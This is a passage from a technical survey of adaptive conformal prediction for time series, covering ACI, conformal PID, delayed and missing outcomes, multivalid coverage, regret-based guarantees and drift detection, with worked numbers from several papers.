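Angelopoulos and colleagues also showed that ACI is a special case of quantile tracking. The tracking update becomes the ACI update when each score is replaced by its rank among the past scores, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 1 − α_t. Because ranks always lie between 0 and 1, ACI's guarantee holds even if the scores grow without limit. But a threshold outside that range admits every value or none, which is why ACI can output infinite or empty sets.

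Direct tracking raises the threshold by only η(1 − α) after a miss, so the threshold stays finite. If the score is an absolute error, a run of hits can still push a small threshold below zero and make the set empty, although "Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction" says that direct tracking avoids empty sets. The full controller can also produce infinite sets through the tangent function, but with C = 1 this would take 227 more misses than expected by step 1,000.

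"Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction" compares ACI with the quantile tracker on the log of Amazon's daily opening share prices from 2006 to 2014, with a target of 90 per cent. At the default step sizes, both had reasonable coverage that swung around the target, and ACI's swings were somewhat larger. Raising ACI's step size from 0.005 to 0.1, and the tracker's from 0.1 to 0.5 times the largest recent score, brought coverage very close to the target for both, but ACI did so by frequently returning infinite sets. With γ = 0.1, two misses in a row take ACI's level from 0.1 to −0.08, and the next eight sets are infinite.

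A practitioner might cap ACI's sets at the largest score seen so far, although this loses the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this version with an autoregressive forecaster and found that it had the same coverage as direct tracking at both pairs of step sizes. Direct tracking gave narrower sets, but the difference depended heavily on the step sizes. The average width was 28.4 for direct tracking and 44.9 for capped ACI with one pair, and 17.6 and 19.5 with the other.

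A test on Google shares isolated the effect of the integral part. The authors deliberately made the tracker's step size very small, and the integral part then steadied its coverage for most of the series. Coverage began to swing again towards the end, which they attribute partly to summing all past misses, because after a long period the total can be close to its target even if recent coverage is poor. They suggest summing over a recent window instead.

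### When the scorecaster helps

Conformal PID showed its clearest gain on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster was a Transformer, a type of neural network, retrained only once a day. Its errors varied with the time of day, and a scorecaster with a seasonal component could predict this variation. Conformal PID covered 90.1 per cent of outcomes with a median set width of 0.175. ACI covered 89.9 per cent with a median set width of 0.426, and at least a tenth of its sets were infinite. The authors expect such large improvements only when the original forecaster is imperfect, as it was here.

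Their other main example used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead, from late 2020 to late 2022. The forecasts came from the ensemble that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. The target coverage was 80 per cent. During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's own sets missed eight times (20 per cent coverage), while conformal PID missed three times (70 per cent). Most of the models in the ensemble treated each state separately, whereas the scorecaster used recent errors, cases and deaths from all 50 states, so it could learn from similar errors in other states.

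Over the whole period, the comparison is less favourable to PID. The ensemble covered 82 per cent, already close to the target, while PID covered 86 per cent with sets that were 37 per cent wider on average. PID did spread its misses better, with at most two in a row compared with six for the ensemble. The experiment did not include ACI, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the extra data and how much from the feedback.

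*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* warns that a poor scorecaster can make both coverage and width less stable. If the scores contain no predictable pattern, the scorecaster's forecasts only add noise. A generic scorecaster noticeably added noise in some of the Amazon runs. The paper expresses doubt that off-the-shelf models will be reliable enough, especially where mistakes have serious consequences, and recommends designing a scorecaster as carefully as the forecaster itself.

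### Combining many controllers

Conformal PID also has more settings than ACI, and Angelopoulos and colleagues chose them by rules of thumb. Liu, Kang and colleagues addressed this in October 2026 with PID-Expert, which averages the thresholds of 343 controllers that have different step sizes and integral settings. PID-Expert tracks each controller's hits and misses separately and gives more weight to controllers with narrow sets and few misses. It also redistributes a little weight at every step, as DtACI does. The penalty for a miss rises by 0.018 when the combined set misses and falls by 0.002 when it hits, but never below zero.

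In a nonlinear simulation, the controllers all covered between 90.1 and 90.9 per cent of outcomes. PID-Expert's sets had an average width of 0.352, compared with 0.360 for the standard controller and 0.348 for the best adequate controller in hindsight. On hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, PID-Expert's sets were 4.8 to 6.6 per cent narrower than those of standard PID, depending on the forecaster. On industrial electricity demand in Ordos, China, they were 1.7 to 3.3 per cent narrower. Coverage stayed within half a percentage point of 90 per cent on both datasets.

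These gains are smaller relative to DtACI, whose average width on the same two datasets was within 2 per cent of PID-Expert's for every forecaster. Standard PID's sets were roughly 2 to 7 per cent wider than DtACI's in all eight comparisons, although its coverage was slightly closer to the target in most of them. In the simulation with smooth drift, however, standard PID's sets were 12 per cent narrower than DtACI's, so which method is better depends on the data. PID-Expert's guarantee is also weaker than ACI's because it limits only excess misses, and only if the miss rate falls below α whenever the penalty is high.

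### Outcomes that arrive late

The COVID-19 example differs from ordinary ACI in another way, because the outcome of each forecast is unknown for four weeks. By then three more forecasts are already waiting for their outcomes. El Halabi and Brandt analyse the case in which every outcome arrives τ steps after its prediction, so that ordinary ACI corresponds to τ = 1. Their update is

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

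With τ = 4, the levels form four separate ACI sequences, one for weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, another for weeks 2, 6, 10 and so on. Each sequence has to correct its own starting error using only a quarter of the outcomes. If all the sequences start at the same level, the bound on the long-run coverage error is τ times the original bound. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it rises from 181/T to 724/T, or 0.072 at T = 10,000.

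Much of this loss comes from keeping the sequences separate. One can instead keep a single level and update it whenever an outcome arrives. The level can then overshoot, because the outcomes for a few sets issued before the latest correction have not yet arrived. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) studies a method of this kind with delays of up to D steps and bounds the level above by 1 + Dγα, so the possible overshoot grows with the delay but is multiplied by the small step size γ. The same reasoning applied to ordinary ACI with a four-step delay gives a bound of about 184/T, only slightly larger than the bound without a delay.

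Late outcomes harm coverage at a particular time more. In El Halabi and Brandt's version of the hidden Markov analysis, the lag term depends on how far the ideal level moves over τ steps instead of one. If the level drifts steadily in one direction, a four-step delay quadruples that distance and doubles the best step size. Their simulations show that the effect of delay also depends on how long errors stay correlated. For autocorrelated errors with coefficient φ, they define the memory as −1/log φ steps, which is about 2 for φ = 0.6 and 100 for φ = 0.99, so a ten-step delay is long relative to the first memory but short relative to the second. The ratio of delay to memory explained interval quality well for these errors, but less well for errors that had changing volatility or switched between regimes.

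### Forecasting several horizons

A forecaster may need to issue prediction sets today for each of the next three days. The simplest solution is to run a separate copy of ACI for each horizon. El Halabi and Brandt describe a 2024 method by Szabadváry that does this, with a separate target, step size and ACI-type guarantee for each horizon. But separate copies don't account for how the errors are related. For example, surprises on Wednesday and Thursday affect the errors of both a three-day forecast made on Monday and one made on Tuesday.

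Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, use this connection in a method called AcMCP. They extend conformal PID to delayed outcomes, with a separate controller for each horizon, and add a scorecaster that models the correlation between successive errors at one horizon and between errors at different horizons from the same starting date. Their theorem guarantees at least the target coverage in the long run at each horizon, even if this error model is wrong, but it does not guarantee that the sets will contain the whole future path at once.

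On electricity demand and spending on eating out, AcMCP often gave narrower sets than multi-step PID at similar coverage, particularly at longer horizons. It did not consistently beat an adaptive benchmark whose step size was tuned on the test data, which is a demanding comparison. The possible gain also depends on the forecaster. If a forecast already makes the best use of everything known when it is issued, its error averages zero given that information, so a scorecaster cannot predict the error's direction.

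In *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024), Yang, Candès and Lei use forecasts for several steps ahead to choose, at each step, the level that best balances the length of future sets against a penalty for misses. The method produced much shorter sets than ACI when the original intervals were poorly calibrated, and similar ones otherwise. However, as Wang and Hyndman point out, it outputs only one-step-ahead sets, so it does not provide coverage at longer horizons. It also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

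Bias-Corrected ACI addresses a simpler flaw, forecasts that consistently err in one direction. Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, trained a ridge regression on 500 observations and never updated it. After the series jumped by 5 units, its predictions were too low by 3.99 on average. ACI kept 90 per cent coverage, but its sets had an average width of 8.67 because it could only widen them around the wrong centre. Correctly centred sets would have needed a width of about 3.43. The corrected method estimates the average recent error at each horizon and shifts the centre by that amount if it is large enough, which reduced the width to 5.50.

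The method's advantage disappeared with a forecaster that adjusted to the jump on its own. On three real datasets without a known shift, the method did 6 to 15 per cent worse than ACI on a combined measure of width and misses, though the differences were not statistically significant. Lade and colleagues compared the method only with plain ACI, using the same threshold above and below the forecast. Separate thresholds, which Angelopoulos and colleagues and Wang and Hyndman use, already correct part of the bias.

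### Use on deployed models

The most realistic tests, such as the COVID-19 experiment, use forecasts from an organisation that publishes them. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, present another such test and an R package for ACI, conformal PID and AcMCP. They applied these methods to electricity prices in five Australian regions, using forecasts that the market operator issues 15 to 60 minutes ahead without prediction intervals. Overall coverage was generally close to the target, but coverage over shorter periods varied with the method and the horizon. Both studies used recorded data, and neither reports running an ACI-type method on a live system. Fasel (2025), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction*, is further from practice because it tests conformal PID on simulated predator–prey and chaotic systems.

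A live system would also need to alert its operators when the model has deteriorated, and ACI has no way to do this. In the ridge regression example, coverage stayed at 90 per cent while the sets became about two and a half times as wide as necessary, so an operator who watched only coverage would have seen nothing wrong. The width and the level α_t do change after a shift, but ACI has no rule for deciding when a change is large enough to matter.

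A conformal martingale is a monitor with a rule for when to raise an alarm. It tracks a notional wealth that grows when the data stop looking exchangeable. Suppose the wealth starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 1.5 when a new score falls in the upper half of the scores so far and by 0.5 when it falls in the lower half. If the data are exchangeable, the two cases are equally likely, so the wealth does not grow on average and has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. If the model's errors increase until 80 per cent of new scores fall in the upper half, the wealth typically grows from 1 to 100 in about 25 steps. Raising an alarm at 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm, but it does not correct the prediction sets. DriftOCP, a later method, combines monitoring with correction by resetting itself when it detects drift.

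### Outcomes that never arrive

For many deployed models, only some outcomes are observed. If ACI skips the update whenever an outcome is missing, its guarantee covers only the observed outcomes. With 5 per cent observed, 10,000 predictions provide about 500 updates, and the guarantee bounds the coverage error on those 500 at 181/500, or 0.36. The observed outcomes may also be unrepresentative, for example if people check only the cases that look suspicious. If no outcomes arrive, the level never changes and ACI is the same as the fixed method. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) connects missing outcomes with late ones through the number of unresolved predictions a system can track. If it can track only one, any outcome that doesn't arrive immediately is lost.

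*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case in which the system must, for each input, either issue a prediction set without ever seeing the outcome or ask for the correct label. This can happen in safety monitoring for language models, where a cheap classifier handles most prompts and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Only the prompts it passes on receive reliable labels.

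Their method, OCPQ, asks for labels at random, at a rate of T^(−1/3) for a stream of T inputs. Each label shows which of a fixed list of thresholds would have covered it. OCPQ uses these results to estimate how well every threshold has done over the whole stream, and favours tight thresholds that would usually have contained the label. Its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

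where M is the number of thresholds and β is a setting chosen by the user. This coverage counts every request for a label as a miss. For 32 thresholds and 8,584 inputs, the guarantee is 0.23 below β. Unlike ACI's, it holds only on average over the random requests, and only if the data do not react to the method's choices. Actual coverage can also stay well above β, which makes the sets larger than necessary.

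Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on WildGuardMix, a benchmark of safe and harmful prompts. The classifier had to label each prompt as safe or assign it to one of 13 categories of risk. They trained it only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79 per cent on those to 59 per cent on prompts rewritten to evade detection. ACI received every label, while OCPQ received about 5 per cent. At similar coverage, ACI gave smaller sets on both kinds of prompt, but Skalse and colleagues call the gap surprisingly small given how few labels OCPQ used. The sets were still large. On the rewritten prompts with β = 0.75, OCPQ with 64 thresholds had 72 per cent coverage, and its sets contained an average of three of the 14 labels.

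## What long-run average coverage does and does not promise

A predictor can meet ACI's long-run guarantee without using the data. Suppose it outputs the set of all possible values nine times in a row, then the empty set, and repeats this forever. The full set always contains the outcome and the empty set never does, so long-run coverage is 90 per cent on any sequence. After T steps, the number of misses is always within one of αT, whereas for ACI with γ = 0.005 the difference can reach 181. The predictor does better than ACI by this measure, even though its sets carry no information about the outcome.

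In nine steps out of ten, the trivial predictor's coverage is 100 per cent, 0.1 above the target. In the tenth it is zero, 0.9 below. These gaps cancel in the average, but their mean size is (9 × 0.1 + 0.9)/10 = 0.18. In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) distinguish this mean size from the gap between average coverage and the target. They prove that the second can never exceed the first, so a method with small gaps at each step also has good long-run coverage. The reverse is false, since the trivial predictor has good long-run coverage but large gaps.

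### Does ACI learn the right level?

*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the trivial predictor and raises a related objection to ACI itself. Because ACI reacts to each hit and miss, it could reach 90 per cent coverage by alternating between sets that are too wide and sets that are too narrow, without ever finding the right level.

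They constructed a sequence on which this happens, with 5,283 scores that rise in equal steps from 0 to 0.5, so each score is larger than all the earlier ones. The level form of ACI takes its cutoff from past scores, which are all too low, so it can cover the next outcome only with the full set. It output the full set on most steps, but occasionally it output a smaller one, missed the outcome, and returned to the full set. If the scores are absolute errors, ACI's intervals had an average width of 1.839 out of a possible 2. The narrowest intervals that contain every outcome have an average width of 0.5, and Bastani and colleagues' method came close, at 0.526.

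The threshold form would not fail this way, because its cutoff can rise above past scores. With η = 0.005, it would stay close to the rising scores and cover about 88 per cent of them. ACI also did well when Bastani and colleagues ran it on the volatility of AMD shares in the usual order. Its coverage was slightly closer to the target than their own method's, although its thresholds fluctuated more.

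Gibbs and Candès replied in the paper that introduced DtACI. If a method only corrects its past mistakes, its sets should cover too much when the level is low and too little when it is high. They therefore grouped the days in their stock-volatility test by DtACI's level and calculated the coverage in each group. Coverage was almost exactly 90 per cent in most groups for all four stocks. In simulations, where they could calculate the ideal level, DtACI's level followed it closely.

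This is good evidence that DtACI did not oscillate on those four stocks, but it supports little beyond that. DtACI tunes its own step size, so the result does not show that ACI with a fixed step size avoids oscillation. The error bars come from resampling the data in blocks of 100 days, and Gibbs and Candès warn that these bars have no guarantee when the distribution shifts. No theorem could rule out oscillation by the level form on all data, because the rising scores are a counterexample.

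### Coverage at each threshold and in each group

Bastani and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the trivial predictor could not meet. Their method, MultiValid Prediction (MVP), is designed to give 90 per cent coverage among steps with roughly the same threshold. The trivial predictor fails this test because its coverage is 100 per cent on the steps where it outputs the full set. MVP is also designed to give 90 per cent coverage within each group of inputs that the user names, such as patients over 60 or patients with diabetes, even if the groups overlap.

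MVP divides the possible thresholds into buckets, 40 in most of the experiments, and records how far coverage has been above or below the target for each combination of bucket and group. When a new input arrives, it does the following:

1. Combine the records of all groups that contain the input, which gives each bucket a positive number if it has covered too much and a negative one if it has covered too little.
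2. If every bucket has covered too much, use the lowest threshold. If every bucket has covered too little, use the highest.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring buckets with opposite signs and choose a threshold at their border. A random draw decides whether it falls just inside one bucket or the other.

The two thresholds in the third step are almost identical, so the draw hardly affects the prediction set. It determines which record the next hit or miss will enter, with probabilities chosen so that the expected effects on the two records nearly cancel. For a combination of bucket and group that occurs n times, the coverage error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Even sets with an exact 90 per cent chance of coverage would show random errors of about this size. The guarantee requires that the scores do not concentrate on single values, which a user can ensure by adding a little noise.

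To test coverage within groups, Bastani and colleagues added noise to the AMD returns on days whose number was divisible by 2, by 3 and so on up to 20. ACI still covered about 90 per cent of all days, but its coverage in most of these groups was below the target, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. MVP's coverage was close to the target in every group.

MVP adapts slowly. When Gibbs and Candès ran a version without groups on their simulations and stock data, it barely responded to shifts and often performed like the fixed method. It weights old and new outcomes equally, and coverage at each threshold is still an average over time. A constant threshold that covers every outcome in a calm year and 80 per cent in an equally long turbulent year therefore meets a 90 per cent target.

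### Regret as a remedy

Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that low regret also rules out the trivial predictor, which switches between thresholds of 1 and 0. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this predictor has an average pinball loss of 0.09, while a constant threshold of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.045. The trivial predictor's regret therefore grows by 0.045 per step.

The protection a regret bound gives depends on whether the loss is measured on the level or the threshold. In the example with rising scores, only the full set contained each outcome, so the best level was always zero. ACI's level stayed near zero, so it had very little regret even though its sets were useless. Measuring regret on the threshold would have revealed the problem.

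Low regret does not guarantee coverage either. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) give an example in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* with a coverage target of 50 per cent. The scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, while the algorithm's thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Every threshold is 0.1 too low, so the algorithm never covers an outcome. But because its thresholds move with the scores, its pinball loss is 0.05 per step, compared with 0.125 for the best fixed threshold, so its regret is negative.

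Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low regret does imply coverage on independent draws from one distribution, provided the algorithm ignores the features of each input and the scores are spread out smoothly. If the threshold may depend on the features, low regret no longer guarantees coverage, even on independent data. For example, there could be two types of input, with scores of 0.5 and 1, and the algorithm could choose thresholds of 0.4 for the first and 0.9 for the second, both below the score.

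Swap regret closes this gap by comparing the algorithm with every rule of the form "whenever you used this threshold, use that one instead". In the example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 reduces the loss to zero, which exposes the error. Ramalingam and colleagues show that, for smoothly spread scores, low swap regret and correct coverage at each threshold imply each other. Applied within groups, swap regret corresponds to MVP's full guarantee. Existing algorithms for swap regret can therefore produce prediction sets with these guarantees, but they still have the weakness of averaging over time.

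Ramalingam and colleagues also extended ACI to overlapping groups. Their method keeps one number per group and sets the threshold to the sum of the numbers for all groups that contain the input. After each outcome, it applies the ACI update to those numbers. Coverage within each group approaches the target if the group keeps appearing often enough, and in their experiments it did so faster than with MVP. However, the method does not guarantee coverage at each threshold.

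### Letting the threshold settle

Another response to the objection is to let the threshold settle when the data are stable, which a constant step size prevents. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, for independent draws and a fixed scoring rule, the threshold form with a constant step size will have zero coverage infinitely often and full coverage infinitely often. This happens because a long enough run of hits or misses eventually pushes the threshold past every possible score.

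This result is less serious than it sounds when the steps are small. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the prediction sets would have to cover 1,800 outcomes in a row for the threshold to fall from 0.9 to zero, which will never happen in practice. Typical fluctuations in coverage matter more. In this example, coverage varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, which would rise to about 5 points if the step size were ten times as large.

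Angelopoulos and colleagues let the step size η_t shrink over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6). On independent draws, the threshold converges to the correct quantile if the step sizes have an infinite sum, so that the threshold can move any distance, and their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Coverage at each step then converges to 90 per cent if the scores have a continuous distribution. The result also holds for a model that is retrained as data arrive, as long as its scoring rule converges.

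Long-run coverage still holds on every sequence. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the coverage error after T steps is at most (B + η_1)/(η_T T). For B = 1 and η_t = t^(−0.6), this bound is 0.05 at T = 10,000, compared with 0.02 for a constant η of 0.005. The larger practical problem is slow adaptation after a shift. By step one million the step size has fallen to 0.00025, so raising the threshold by 0.1 takes more than 440 misses. The user can reset the step size to a larger value, and long-run coverage still holds if resets are rare enough, but the theory doesn't provide a way to recognise when a reset is due.

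### Measuring coverage at every step

Liang and colleagues replace the long-run average with a stricter measure, training-conditional regret. At each step, they take the probability, given all past data, that the next set will contain its outcome, and measure its distance from 1 − α. The regret is the expected sum of these distances. Despite its name, it does not compare the algorithm's loss with that of a fixed threshold. The trivial predictor has a regret of 0.18T over T steps.

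The DriftOCP method works in blocks of increasing length: 3 steps, then 9, then 27, and so on. Within a block, the threshold stays fixed at the (1 − α)-quantile of the previous block's scores. After each outcome, DriftOCP checks every stretch of the current block that ends at the present. If the number of covered outcomes in a stretch of n steps differs from (1 − α)n by more than σ√n, where σ is the alarm threshold, it declares a drift and restarts with a short block. It checks every stretch because a single total could miss a drift in which periods of too much and too little coverage cancel out.

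If the score distribution changes abruptly N times, the training-conditional regret is of order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. With four changes in 10,000 steps, this gives an average gap of about 0.02, ignoring constants. For gradual drift, the order is √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3), where K is the sum of the distances the score distribution moves between consecutive steps. DriftOCP achieves these rates without knowing N or K, and Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can achieve better ones.

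The constants are again far from practical. The theorem uses an alarm threshold of σ = 24√(log 4τ) for a block that begins at step τ. With a 90 per cent target, this threshold is so high that no alarm can sound in the first 9,800 steps, even if every set misses. A usable version needs a lower threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

DriftOCP also requires independent data. The distribution may change over time, but one outcome must not influence the next, and the scoring rule must come from separate data. A second version allows a model trained on the same stream if changing one training point has little effect on its predictions, but the data must still be independent. Share prices and epidemics violate this assumption unless the forecasting model removes nearly all the dependence from the scores.

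### The price of a strict average

A user who does not know whether the data will be stable might want both long-run coverage on every sequence and coverage close to 90 per cent at each step when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Gui and colleagues determined in November 2026 how far these two guarantees are compatible. They require the coverage error after T steps to be at most κT^(−β) on every sequence, where κ is a constant and β, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the requirement is. ACI with a constant step size meets this requirement with β = 1.

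To measure the cost on independent data, they compare a method with an ideal one that knows the distribution and always has exactly a 90 per cent chance of coverage. The cost is the expected number of steps on which one method covers the outcome and the other does not. Gui and colleagues prove that the smallest cost any method can guarantee is of order

T^max(1/2, β).

Up to β = 1/2, the long-run coverage requirement does not change the rate at which regret grows, because any method must learn the right cutoff from data, and that alone adds regret of about √T. Beyond β = 1/2, the requirement causes most of the regret, even for a method that knows the distribution.

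The number of misses varies by chance even when the prediction sets are perfect. Over a million predictions, sets that each have exactly a 90 per cent chance of coverage miss 100,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000,000) = 300. ACI with γ = 0.005 and α_1 = 0.1 guarantees a total within 181 of 100,000. With perfect sets, the total would fall outside that range more than half the time, so ACI has to depart from them to meet its guarantee. In general, a guarantee that the miss rate over T predictions is within κT^(−β) of its target lets the number of misses deviate by at most κT^(1−β), while chance deviations are about √T. If β is above 1/2, the allowed deviation eventually becomes smaller than the chance deviation.

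Gui and colleagues also found a method, truncated split conformal prediction, that achieves the smallest possible rate. It uses the ordinary split conformal set, recalculated from all past scores, unless the next outcome could break the limit. In that case it uses one of the trivial predictor's two sets. It outputs the full set if one more miss would make the total too high, and the empty set if one more hit would make the total too low.

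ACI incurs a larger penalty because it moves its threshold after every outcome, even when the total is far from the limit. Step sizes proportional to t^(−(1−β)) give the same long-run guarantee for β below 1, and with them ACI's penalty is of order T^((1+β)/2). The table compares the two methods after a million steps, for κ = 2 and ignoring the constants in the penalties.

| β | Largest permitted coverage error | Cost of truncated split conformal | Cost of ACI |
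|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 16,000 | 126,000 |

In simulations of 250,000 steps with these three values of β, ACI's total disagreements with the ideal method grew faster than the truncated method's every time, at rates consistent with the theory. With a constant step size, both totals grow in proportion to T, but one can still be much larger than the other. On independent data, ACI with γ = 0.005 has an average coverage gap of about 0.012, or roughly 12,000 disagreements in a million steps. By a similar rough calculation, truncated split conformal prediction with the same limit of 181 would have about 700, most of them from learning the cutoff and only about 200 from forced sets.

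This advantage holds for stable data, but ACI was designed for data that shift. Split conformal prediction based on all past scores adapts slowly. If its miss rate rose to 20 per cent and stayed there, the truncated method would soon reach its upper limit and then have to output the full set about half the time to bring the rate back to 10 per cent. ACI would widen its sets instead. Gui and colleagues describe producing informative sets under drift as an open question for methods that must meet a long-run limit.

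### Why keep the long-run guarantee?

The argument for the long-run guarantee is that nothing much stronger is possible without assumptions about the data. Suppose a method guaranteed 90 per cent coverage at every step, on every possible sequence. If its set left out even one value, an adversary could choose that value as the outcome, and coverage at that step would be zero. The method would have to output the full set every time, which is infinite if the outcome can be any number. Choosing sets at random does not help much, because each possible value would still have to be in the set with at least 90 per cent probability. The average width would still be infinite, and a method that output the full set 90 per cent of the time and the empty set otherwise would be among the best available.

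This argument does not apply to long-run average coverage, because a method can make up for a miss later. ACI can therefore meet its coverage guarantee on every sequence and still give narrow sets when the scores are predictable.
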